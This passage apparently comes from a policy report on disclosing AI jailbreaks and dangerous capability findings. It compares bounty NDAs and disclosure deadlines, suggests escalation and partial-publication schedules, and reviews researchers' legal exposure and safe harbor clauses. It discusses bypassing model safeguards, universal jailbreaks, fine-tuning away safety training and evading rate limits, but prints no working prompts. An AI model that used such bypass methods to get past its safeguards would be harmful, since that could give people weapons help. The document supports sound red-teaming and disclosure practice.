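| Anthropic, for flaws it reports | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |
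| VulnCheck | 120 days, no extensions | 7 days |
| RCE Security | 45 days, or 14 if the vendor doesn't answer | No separate limit given |

While a flaw is secret, the vendor saves money by postponing the repair, and its customers carry the risk without knowing it. A deadline discourages delay because the vendor knows that customers will soon learn of the flaw and ask why it did nothing. Another reason for deadlines, according to CERT/CC, is that finders who can't rely on someone to publish responsibly often feel they have to publish everything themselves to force a repair.

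By 2020, vendors were meeting Project Zero's 90-day deadline for fixes on 97.7% of its reports, according to a Project Zero post quoted by Security Magazine. The deadline alone doesn't explain this high rate, because Project Zero also had skilled staff who wrote clear reports.

Deadlines are less effective when maintainers lack the staff to meet them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not hear about every patch. Still, it has had to give maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*,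 expects maintainers to "burn out and give up" under the new limits. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could also push them to fix the flaws it reports before more dangerous ones.

Google and Anthropic shortened their limits anyway because they think AI has made secrecy less valuable. If one person can use a model to find a flaw, someone else with a similar model may find it during the embargo. If the chance of that is 1% a week, it is about 12% over 90 days. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, it is about 74% over 90 days and 36% over 30 days. These weekly rates are invented, but they illustrate why an embargo that was reasonable in 2021 may now leave users exposed.

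### A deadline without a complete repair

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws are based on the assumption that the vendor can make publication safe, or at least safer, by the deadline. A developer may only be able to make a jailbreak work less often. If a jailbreak succeeded in 30 of 40 trials before a new filter and in 1 of 40 afterwards, the filter has clearly helped, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13%.

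Project Zero has run into a milder form of this problem. It often argued with vendors about whether a flaw counted as fixed, especially in code that runs on the vendor's own servers. Vendors have also begun to try measures other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. The team will still track repairs, but it no longer bases the disclosure date on them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, the team says it ignores severity because a flaw's severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find it.

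A rule that allows researchers to publish unfixed flaws can work for software, but it is a bad rule for findings about weapons. If Project Zero publishes an unfixed browser flaw, people can switch browsers or turn off a feature, whereas people put at risk by a published technique for getting weapons help from an AI model can do nothing to protect themselves. The developer knows that a responsible researcher won't publish such a technique, so threatening to do so puts little pressure on the developer.

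Part of Project Zero's reasoning also doesn't apply to models that run on a company's servers. The team ended the extra month because attackers can study a software patch and work out the flaw almost immediately, so withholding the details afterwards protects nobody. Outsiders can't take apart a filter on Anthropic's servers in the same way, so keeping the technique secret after the repair can still be useful, particularly if it works on another company's model or on an older version that people can still use.

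The software rules allow more time for unusually hard repairs. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. For an open-weight model, the comparable repairs happen outside the model, for example in DNA screening, and could take years.

The deadline can still be useful if it applies to only part of the finding. By day 45, say, the developer would have to tell the public that it received a report, how severe it judged the problem to be, and what it had done in response. A researcher can credibly threaten to reveal that much. The technique would stay secret until a named group of specialists agreed that publication was safe, which might never happen.

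### What the programs require

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), its first biology contest, included the clause "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI repeated the clause for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For the permanent program, it announced only that participants will sign an NDA.

Anthropic's biology bounty has more detailed public terms. Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They may not reveal the test questions, the other participants' names, or details of the models and filters without permission. They also may not disclose any jailbreaks outside the program, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may use, share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely.

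Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program is much more open. It requires no NDA and, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, explicitly allows participants to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

| Program | NDA | When the researcher may publish | May she tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounties | Yes | No date given | Not clearly |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Not clearly |
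| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | No | Once both sides agree on timing | Yes |
| Anthropic security bounty | None mentioned | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |

Under its security bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to mention a flaw to anyone until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no deadline, so a researcher who takes this literally could wait indefinitely. It is unclear whether the rule applies to someone who emails a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope.

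Google, by contrast, is moving toward more disclosure of conventional flaws. Under its *Expanding Transparency* policy, it will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose cuts before publication. The policy won't cover jailbreaks, which are outside Google's bounty program, but it shows that a large company can publish reports by default and still remove sensitive details.

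### Arguments for and against broad secrecy

Unlike a software exploit, which often needs adapting to each target, a technique for getting weapons help from a model may fit in a single message that any reader can try at once. People who would misuse such a technique are already looking for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Even after the developer fixes the problem, a small change to the wording might defeat the new filter.

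A developer also has reason to want a rule that participants can't misread. If the agreement let them describe their work "at a high level", some would accidentally reveal too much. The biology bounties pay people to collect dangerous answers, so the company needs some control over what participants do with those answers.

These are good reasons to protect the prompts, the answers and the test questions, but they don't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed and that the developer fixed it in March. Without such facts, the public can't tell how many serious reports a company receives each year or how long it takes to fix the problems. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, and that model's users stay exposed if the participant therefore says nothing.

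The terms are even harder to defend when OpenAI rejects a finding, because its clause covers findings and has no published exception for rejected ones. If the company correctly decides that a participant's jailbreak isn't serious, there is little reason to keep her from describing it. If the jailbreak is too dangerous to describe, the company should be fixing it. A technique that gets the model to answer only three of the five test questions earns no prize but could still hurt people. In that case, the developer could explain the rejection and keep only the dangerous part confidential.

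Secrecy also protects less when a model is easy to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Keeping one such jailbreak secret would do little to slow an attacker, whereas hiding the only known jailbreak for a well-defended model does much more.

Some researchers refuse these terms. VulnCheck won't take part in any program that forbids public disclosure. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effect of an NDA before they report, since the agreement may limit whom they can turn to later.

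Anthropic has already changed one agreement under pressure. Partners in its Project Glasswing at first worked under confidentiality terms that worried Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who argued that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (quoted in Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic Just Loosened the Mythos NDA. The Asymmetry Got Worse, Not Better* (2026), from the newsletter Virtual Uncle, says that Anthropic revised the terms on 18 May to let partners share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure norms. Those partners are mostly large companies, while the individuals in the biology bounty have less bargaining power, and the bounty's published terms still date from March.

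The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeps most of the protection and removes most of these objections. It would still need a deadline for developers to answer requests to publish, so that they couldn't refuse by staying silent.

### When OpenAI is the one reporting

In June 2025, OpenAI published rules for reporting flaws that its tools find in other organisations' software. It left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to repair (OpenAI, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Google and Anthropic later saw the same growth in AI-discovered flaws and concluded that vendors should get less time.

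A revised version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), appeared that September. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but it may go ahead without consent in several situations:

- Attackers are using the flaw.
- The vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond.
- The vendor is unlikely to act, or hasn't acted with enough diligence.
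- Publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest.
- The law requires it.

OpenAI may also publish if it and the vendor materially disagree about a vulnerability's severity or repair. It can take the matter to CISA or a similar body without the vendor's agreement, and it generally does not participate in bug bounty programs.

The published terms of OpenAI's biology bounty give participants none of these options. If OpenAI is slow, disputes the severity or stops replying, they have no stated right to publish or to tell a government agency. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which applies to people who report ordinary software flaws, is closer to the outbound rules. It asks them to keep the details private while OpenAI works on a fix, but doesn't say how long a fix may take. OpenAI aims to acknowledge their reports within three business days.

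The difference is partly reasonable because OpenAI's outbound policy concerns software flaws, which vendors can usually patch, while a biology jailbreak could do much more damage if it became public. That justifies denying researchers the right to publish the technique, but not the right to report it to a government body. OpenAI keeps that right for itself, and reporting exposes the technique to far fewer people than publication does.

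Anthropic is similarly inconsistent. When it reports a flaw and hears nothing for 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the disclosure deadline expires. Its biology bounty gives participants neither a coordinator nor a deadline. Anthropic is consistent on severity, though, generally deferring to the maintainer's judgment when it reports a flaw and expecting finders to defer to its own when it runs the program.

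### Publishing part of a finding

In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists without giving its details. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Readers learn that Apple has a problem to fix and can later check how long the fix took.

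Willis (2025), who announced Project Zero's trial, described it as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He accepted that some vendors would get unwelcome attention, but argued that software flaws no longer alarm people.

The same is true of jailbreaks for most models, so a developer could announce one within days without telling attackers much. A capability report is different, because learning that a model gives good help with a certain weapon may be what helps an attacker most. The developer should restrict the model before announcing anything about such a finding, and even then should describe the subject only in very general terms.

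The following schedule is a suggestion for both kinds of report:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That a report exists, with the product and date | Public | Within a week for a jailbreak; after access is restricted for a capability |
| Severity level, and date of the repair | Public | On the day of the repair, or by day 45 if there is none |
| General type of technique | Public | After every affected developer has had time to respond |
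| Exact prompts and test results | Vetted researchers | After the repair |
| The model's dangerous answers | A few named specialists | Only when they need them to check the claim |

A notice about a jailbreak might read:

> On 3 March an outside researcher reported a technique that got past our safeguards against help with biological weapons. We confirmed it the next day and rated it high. On 9 March we deployed a new filter, which stops the technique in nearly all of our tests. We have warned three other developers. We will not publish the technique or the model's answers. Qualified researchers can apply to an independent institute to examine the test results.

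This gives an attacker almost no useful information, but gives everyone else a date, a severity level and a claim that someone can check. Only the vetted readers receive the exact failure rate, because attackers could use a published rate to work out how many times to try.

An outside institute should decide who counts as qualified, since a developer might turn away its critics. The institute would confirm each applicant's identity and purpose, record who opened the files, and require a promise not to copy them. Capable researchers without a university or company affiliation may still find it hard to get access under this vetting.

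To prove that she had a finding by a certain date, a researcher can also publicly post a hash of her report while keeping the report itself secret. In *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, a forum discussion of the trial, a commenter called tptacek recalls this as an old habit. The researcher should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the wording of a short report and check the guess against the hash.

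### When the developer doesn't answer, says no or does nothing

A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement should ask the developer in writing for permission before she tells anyone else, and get legal advice if it refuses or doesn't reply, because breaking the agreement may make her liable. A researcher who hasn't yet reported should look for a channel that doesn't require her to sign anything. The steps below are suggestions for someone who has signed nothing. At every stage, she keeps the technique and the model's answers out of public view.

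If the developer is silent:

1. After two business days, she sends the same harmless summary to every other address the company publishes, including its security form, and asks for a named person.
2. After seven days, she writes again and gives the date on which she will contact a coordinator.
3. After 15 days, she asks CERT/CC or a government body for help. If attackers are already using the technique, she does this on the first day.
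4. If she already knows that another developer's model has the same problem, she sends that company its own summary at the same time.
5. After 45 days, she may publish the fact that she reported a serious safety problem and received no answer.

RCE Security's experience supports going to a coordinator after about two weeks without a reply. The firm says that in 95% of its past attempts, a vendor that hadn't replied within 14 days was unlikely to reply at all. This is one small firm's estimate about software vendors, but Anthropic chose nearly the same interval for its own reports.

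CERT/CC first checks the report and decides whether to accept the case. If it does, it tries to contact the vendor and starts planning to publish, typically 45 days after its first contact attempt. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on the product, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

Before sending CERT/CC anything hazardous, the researcher should get its agreement not to publish the technique. CERT/CC may share details before publication with other vendors, outside experts and its sponsors. Although this is sensible for a browser flaw, it is risky for a finding about weapons. CERT/CC also gives the researcher's name to the vendor unless she asks it not to.

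If the developer rejects the report, she should ask for the reason, because each reason calls for a different reply:

- If staff couldn't reproduce the behaviour, she can give them the settings or session identifier they lacked and ask how many times they tried.
- If they call the finding out of scope, she can ask which team handles it.
- If they say someone reported it earlier, she can ask when they expect to repair it.
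- If they judge it minor, she can ask for the comparison they used and for a second opinion from an outside expert.

If the developer still rejects the report and the researcher still believes the finding is dangerous, she can take it to a coordinator and disclose the rejection. She can also tell the developer that she plans to publish a general description, and allow two weeks for objections to particular sentences. The technique may still be unsafe to post after a rejection, since the developer may have misjudged it.

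If the developer accepts the report but doesn't fix the problem, the researcher should ask what it has done so far and when it will next review the case. A developer that is making progress deserves more time. Anthropic allows maintainers 14 extra days on request in that situation, which is a reasonable first extension. If the developer has stopped working on the problem, the researcher can go to a coordinator and, after the deadline, publish the dates and the developer's explanation. If the developer has decided to accept the risk, the researcher should ask it to say so publicly, so that customers can decide whether to keep using the model.

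If nobody had answered the microbiologist's message of 14 September, she would have contacted CERT/CC on 29 September. On or after 29 October, she could have posted a short notice naming the developer and the date of her report. The notice should not mention biology or that she needed no jailbreak, because a reader with bad intentions could then work out which model to ask and that an ordinary question might be enough.

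## Legal risks for the researcher and what a safe harbor covers

A researcher who reports a jailbreak, or publishes a notice about one, describes under her own name how she got a model to do something its terms probably forbid. No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for testing a model in good faith. But the laws she might break are broad and vary by country, and a few apply whatever her motive.

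This section is general information, not legal advice. Anyone who has received a legal threat, or who plans tests involving weapons or illegal images, needs a lawyer in their own country.

### Breach of contract

Users of a hosted model agree to terms of service, which usually include an acceptable use policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven developers and found that the terms of popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards. A researcher can therefore break her contract by testing a model for flaws.

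Breaking a developer's terms of service is not in itself a crime. Only the developer can sue over it, and to recover much money, the developer would normally have to show that the breach caused a loss. A researcher who reported a jailbreak privately has usually caused very little loss. In practice, developers are more likely to close her account than to sue.

A confidentiality agreement carries more risk because the researcher has signed a specific promise. If she breaks it, the developer can ask a court to award damages and to stop her from publishing.

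At least one company, Midjourney, has used its terms to warn off outside testers. After an artist reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, the company changed its terms to threaten legal action and permanent bans. Longpre and colleagues quote another passage warning users who infringe copyright at Midjourney's expense that "we're going to come find You". Downloaded models can also come with restrictive terms. Longpre and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 ends if someone uses the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit.

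### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can sue, usually by showing that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can easily reach that amount.

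In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence of exceeding authorised access. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had misused the database but had not exceeded his access, because his job allowed him into that part of it. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who words a question cleverly is probably still using the part of the service she paid for.

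The Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy for the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* gives researchers further protection. Under the policy, prosecutors won't charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a website open to the public. That charge requires that the operator closed off part of the computer through code or configuration, and that the person knew the facts that put it off limits. Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research, and they must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone.

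An agent test can easily cross the policy's line. If a researcher's agent opens another customer's files and she deliberately keeps reading, she has entered an area that the operator closed to her. A jailbreak is much harder to describe as entering a closed area, because a filter that blocks some answers doesn't divide the computer into separate files or accounts.

The good-faith rule covers only testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and the findings must mainly serve the safety of the service or its users. The microbiologist found no security flaw, and the people at risk from a weapon mostly don't use the chatbot. She hardly needs the rule because she only asked ordinary questions through her own account, but someone who deliberately tests a model for weapons help might need it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry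 framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this point.

A researcher can also lose her protection partway through a project. If the developer sends her a clear written demand to stop and she understands it, the Department of Justice treats any later access as unauthorised. The department also tells prosecutors to give weight to threats to national security and risks of bodily harm, which could count against someone collecting weapons procedures. When it announced the policy, it warned that finding flaws to extort money from a product's owner is not good-faith research.

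The Justice Department's charging policy gives no one a right enforceable in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, points out that the policy has no effect on civil claims. A developer could therefore still sue over conduct that the department would not charge.

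No one is publicly known to have been charged under the CFAA for testing an AI model in good faith. The closest dispute so far is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI sought dismissal by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument in its defense and did not sue the newspaper under the CFAA, but the argument shows how a company might describe unwelcome testing.

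### Section 1201 of US copyright law

Section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law in 1998, bans getting around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the violator acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. AI researchers feared that a model's filters might count as such a measure, and a tester hoping for a bounty could appear to be acting for gain.

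Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed when a petition in the round that ended in 2024 requested one for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics wanted the new exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Film and software groups opposed the exemption, and some argued that contracts rather than technical measures were hindering researchers.

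The Office refused the exemption in October 2024, but mostly because it thought researchers didn't need one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) went through the methods that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** Someone who logs in with valid details does not circumvent anything, even if she opened the account after a ban or borrowed it from a colleague. Hacking the login system could break the law.
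- **Rate limits.** A limit on the number of requests only makes users wait, so it does not control access in the sense the law requires. Spacing out requests complies with the limit. Switching internet addresses to avoid it did not appear to be circumvention either.
- **Safeguards.** A filter does not work like a lock, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass through it. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt. Fine-tuning a model until its safety training weakens would be hard to bring under the law for similar reasons.

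The Office also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and completed his project. The Office concluded that the obstacle in both cases was the company's control of its own service, which a copyright exemption would not change.

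This reasoning would help a researcher defend herself, but a court could still disagree with it. The Office called parts of the evidence thin and said it was not approving the conduct. Suzy Wilson, a senior official there, told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgment on the underlying policy (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that researchers are probably still barred from breaking encryption or copy protection to study an AI system for purposes other than security.

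The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round of exemption proceedings. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sorts the new petitions into ten classes and sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments. The Office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely. The case for an AI research exemption would be stronger with an example that was missing in 2024, of a researcher who had planned to get past a real access control and gave up because of section 1201.

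### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that the user knows is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. More serious offences cover damaging a system and supplying tools for computer crime. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service normally bring these cases.

Accessing a system is not an offence if the person who controls it has consented. But in 1999 the House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The case concerned an American Express employee who opened customer accounts she had no reason to view. A prosecutor could try to argue that a subscriber may use a chatbot but has no permission to obtain the answers its filters withhold. No court is known to have ruled on that argument. It is weaker here than in the American Express case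 because the chatbot's answers are not somebody else's records.

The Act as Parliament passed it has no defence for research in the public interest. British prosecutors must consider whether a case serves the public interest, but they have made no detailed promise like the Justice Department's. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities. A researcher should check whether that defence has become law, and whether it covers only security flaws. No prosecution for good-faith testing of an AI model is publicly known under either the Act or the CFAA.

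### Export controls and weapons information

A researcher can break export rules by sending an email. US rules restrict sharing certain technical information about weapons, dangerous pathogens and chemicals with people abroad, and sometimes with foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and prosecutors can bring charges for wilful violations. Published information is generally exempt, which protects most academic work. The microbiologist's transcript is riskier because it contains corrections she could not find in the literature. The United Kingdom also controls electronic transfers of this kind of technical information.

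The export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 applied to the developer, not to the researchers who reported the jailbreak. No case against an outside tester is publicly known. Before sending the full evidence, a researcher should ask which country the people reading it work in.

In the United States, holding information about a weapon is not usually a crime in itself. A federal law on teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction applies only if the person intends the information to help a violent crime, or knows that the recipient plans one. The Atomic Energy Act is stricter about nuclear weapons and can restrict design information even if the person who worked it out never saw a secret document. In 1979, the government obtained a court order that temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had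 based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

British law is stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The suspect does not have to be planning anything. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has listed academic research and journalism as examples. Once the defendant produces evidence of such an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. A university researcher with an approved project could produce that evidence fairly easily, but a hobbyist with a folder of answers from a jailbroken model would find it harder.

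### Images that are illegal to possess

A researcher may keep other kinds of harmful output as evidence if she stores them safely, but she may not keep sexual images of children. US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing such images, whatever the motive, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. The law provides a narrow defence for someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them, or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them.

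UK law also covers realistic generated images. Having a legitimate reason can be a defence to possessing such an image but not to making one, and courts treat downloading as making. A researcher who prompts a model to test whether it will produce such an image could therefore commit the more serious offence if it does. Prosecutors in both countries have won convictions against people who made these images with AI, but none of the publicly known cases involved a safety researcher.

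In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet. Authorised testers could check, without committing an offence, whether a model would produce illegal images. The scheme would protect an independent researcher only if ministers authorised her or her organisation.

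A researcher who comes across a child sexual abuse image by accident should stop, avoid forwarding or copying it, even as a screenshot for the developer, and contact the proper authority without attaching it. In the United States this is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in the United Kingdom it is the police or the Internet Watch Foundation. Of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed for FLARE-AI, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on such material.

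### How a safe harbor works

A safe harbor reduces the risks that the developer controls. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched one for AI research that any company using its platform can adopt. Earlier proposals include a 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues and the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which combined legal protection with an open reporting interface. The proposals have similar clauses, each addressing a different legal problem.

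The first clause **authorises the research**. Liability under the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act depends on whether the computer's owner allowed the access, so a company that gives permission in advance removes the basis of most hacking claims. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* extends this permission to testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough for a capability report.

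A second clause **waives conflicting terms**. Without it, a developer could invite people to test its model in its disclosure policy but forbid the same testing in its terms of service. The waiver covers only the research, so a tester who later uses a jailbreak they found for other purposes is in breach of the terms.

The **promise not to sue** covers claims that might survive the first two clauses. Under HackerOne's version, the company also won't report the researcher to the authorities or take action over technical measures she bypassed, which addresses the risk of a claim under section 1201. If someone else sues her, the company will confirm on request that she acted in good faith. GitHub, the code-hosting company, makes a similar promise for software research and also won't give a researcher's name to an affected third party without her written permission.

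**Protection from suspension** needs a separate clause, because a company can keep its promise not to sue and still close a researcher's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues call this protection a technical safe harbor. They propose that developers make reasonable efforts not to penalise research accounts, offer a transparent appeal and restore any account suspended by mistake. To tell researchers from attackers, they suggest that either a university or non-profit approve people in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access keys it hands out, or an independent reviewer examine suspensions afterwards.

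Finally, the **good-faith conditions** require the researcher, in return, to avoid harming people, stay within scope, leave other users' data alone and report what she finds. HackerOne's examples of bad faith include withholding a finding until someone pays and copying a model to build a competing product. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to individuals and the public. IBM probably means damage to its systems, but an embarrassing finding also harms a company, so a developer should say what kind of harm it means.

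The value of these conditions depends on who decides whether a researcher has met them. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this, so a company that had reason to be annoyed with a researcher could withdraw the protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues consider removing this power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies, takes the same position. If the two sides can't agree, they should refer to common research practice, and the company should not remove protection retroactively.

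Many software companies copy their safe harbor from a free template. The table compares its wording with the two AI versions.

| Clause | Longpre and colleagues (2024) | HackerOne (2026) | Free software template |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any model behaviour, including what the usage policy forbids | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes in AI systems | Security vulnerabilities and exposed data |
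| Treats research as authorised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No claim over bypassed technical measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waives conflicting terms | Yes, for the research only | Yes, on a limited basis | Yes, on a limited basis |
| Protects accounts from suspension | Reasonable efforts, appeal and reinstatement | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| Helps if someone else sues | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes |
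| Accidental breaches | Not addressed | Not addressed | No legal action if made in good faith |

The best policy for AI research would take its scope from either AI version, its account protection from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, and its treatment of honest mistakes from the software template. Honest mistakes matter here because a microbiologist reading a disclosure policy for the first time is more likely than a professional tester to break a rule by accident.

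Developers may worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so it gives criminals nothing new. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions in weapons cases, because an attacker needs only one good answer from the model and won't care what an investigation finds afterwards. A developer could reasonably suspend an account at the first sign of weapons work, as long as a person reviews the case quickly and restores the account of anyone who has reported what they saw.

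### What developers offer

None of the seven developers in the 2024 comparison gave outside researchers full protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, attributes companies' reluctance to allow testing to a fear that it would expose flaws in their products. OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading an early draft, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities these phrases covered. A hobbyist or a microbiologist doing her ordinary work might not qualify as academic.

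Anthropic's disclosure policy is narrower. CyberScoop quotes its definition of good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, with no more intrusion than is needed to prove it. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so jailbreaks are not reportable under it, and someone who finds one can't easily meet the definition. Anthropic still invites jailbreak reports by email, and it would be strange for the company to punish people for sending them, but the invitation doesn't promise protection for the testing that led to the report.

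People admitted to a private bounty are in a better position because the developer has agreed to their tests in advance. They give up more of their freedom to publish in return.

HackerOne's AI safe harbor could close part of this gap if developers adopted it. New programs on the platform get the safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's launch announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. A badge on a program's page shows whether its owner has adopted them.

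### What a safe harbor cannot do

A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. Suppose a researcher uses Claude through a coding app that runs on another company's cloud service. Anthropic can promise not to sue her, but the app maker and the cloud provider have made no such promise. If her agent unexpectedly visits someone else's website during the test, that website's owner hasn't promised this either. HackerOne's wording covers only AI systems that the company offering the safe harbor owns or controls.

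A company cannot waive criminal law, so HackerOne goes too far when it claims that a good safe harbor statement assures researchers that they "will not face legal risk" merely for helping an organisation. The company's permission can defeat a hacking charge because it makes the access authorised, but it has no effect on laws about abuse images, terrorist information or exports. Even a promise not to report the researcher has limits, since US online services must report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask governments to issue their own guidance and, where necessary, change the law.

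The testing also has to fall within the program's scope. HackerOne tells companies that adopting a safe harbor "does not change the program scopes". A company could display the AI badge and still exclude jailbreaks, leaving researchers unsure which statement applies. HackerOne's terms cover research that someone reports while the program is active, so it is less clear whether they protect someone who tested a model, found nothing and sent no report.

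Developers could remove much of this doubt with one additional clause. The following is an illustration:

> If you report a problem to us in good faith and it turns out to be outside our scope, we will treat what you did before reporting it as authorised. We will not sue you or close your account because of it. If we ask you in writing to stop testing, this protection still covers what you did before you received our message.

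The clause protects a researcher who misread the scope, but it does not allow her to continue testing after the company has objected. Until developers adopt something similar, a researcher can describe her planned test to the security team and ask whether it is acceptable before she starts. Written approval may protect her better than a general policy that may or may not apply to her.

### Laws that protect people who report AI risks

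Recent AI laws mostly protect developers' employees and the evaluators developers choose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a safe harbor for outsiders. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to give independent evaluators free access. They also promise not to use legal or technical means to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid serious risks to public safety, make no threats and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

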